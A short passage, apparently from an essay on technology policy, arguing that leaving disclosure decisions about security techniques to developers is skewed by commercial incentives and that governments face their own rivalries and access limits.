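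This is a reasonable limit for a security manual, but it leaves the choice to developers, who have a stake in it. A company loses commercially if a useful technique spreads and gains little when its competitors' customers benefit, so it will tend to keep techniques secret even when the public would be better off if they were shared. It may also publish a technique that earns it prestige and helps someone else do harm. Governments could weigh these effects more fairly, but they have rivalries of their own and would have to learn a secret technique before they could judge it.
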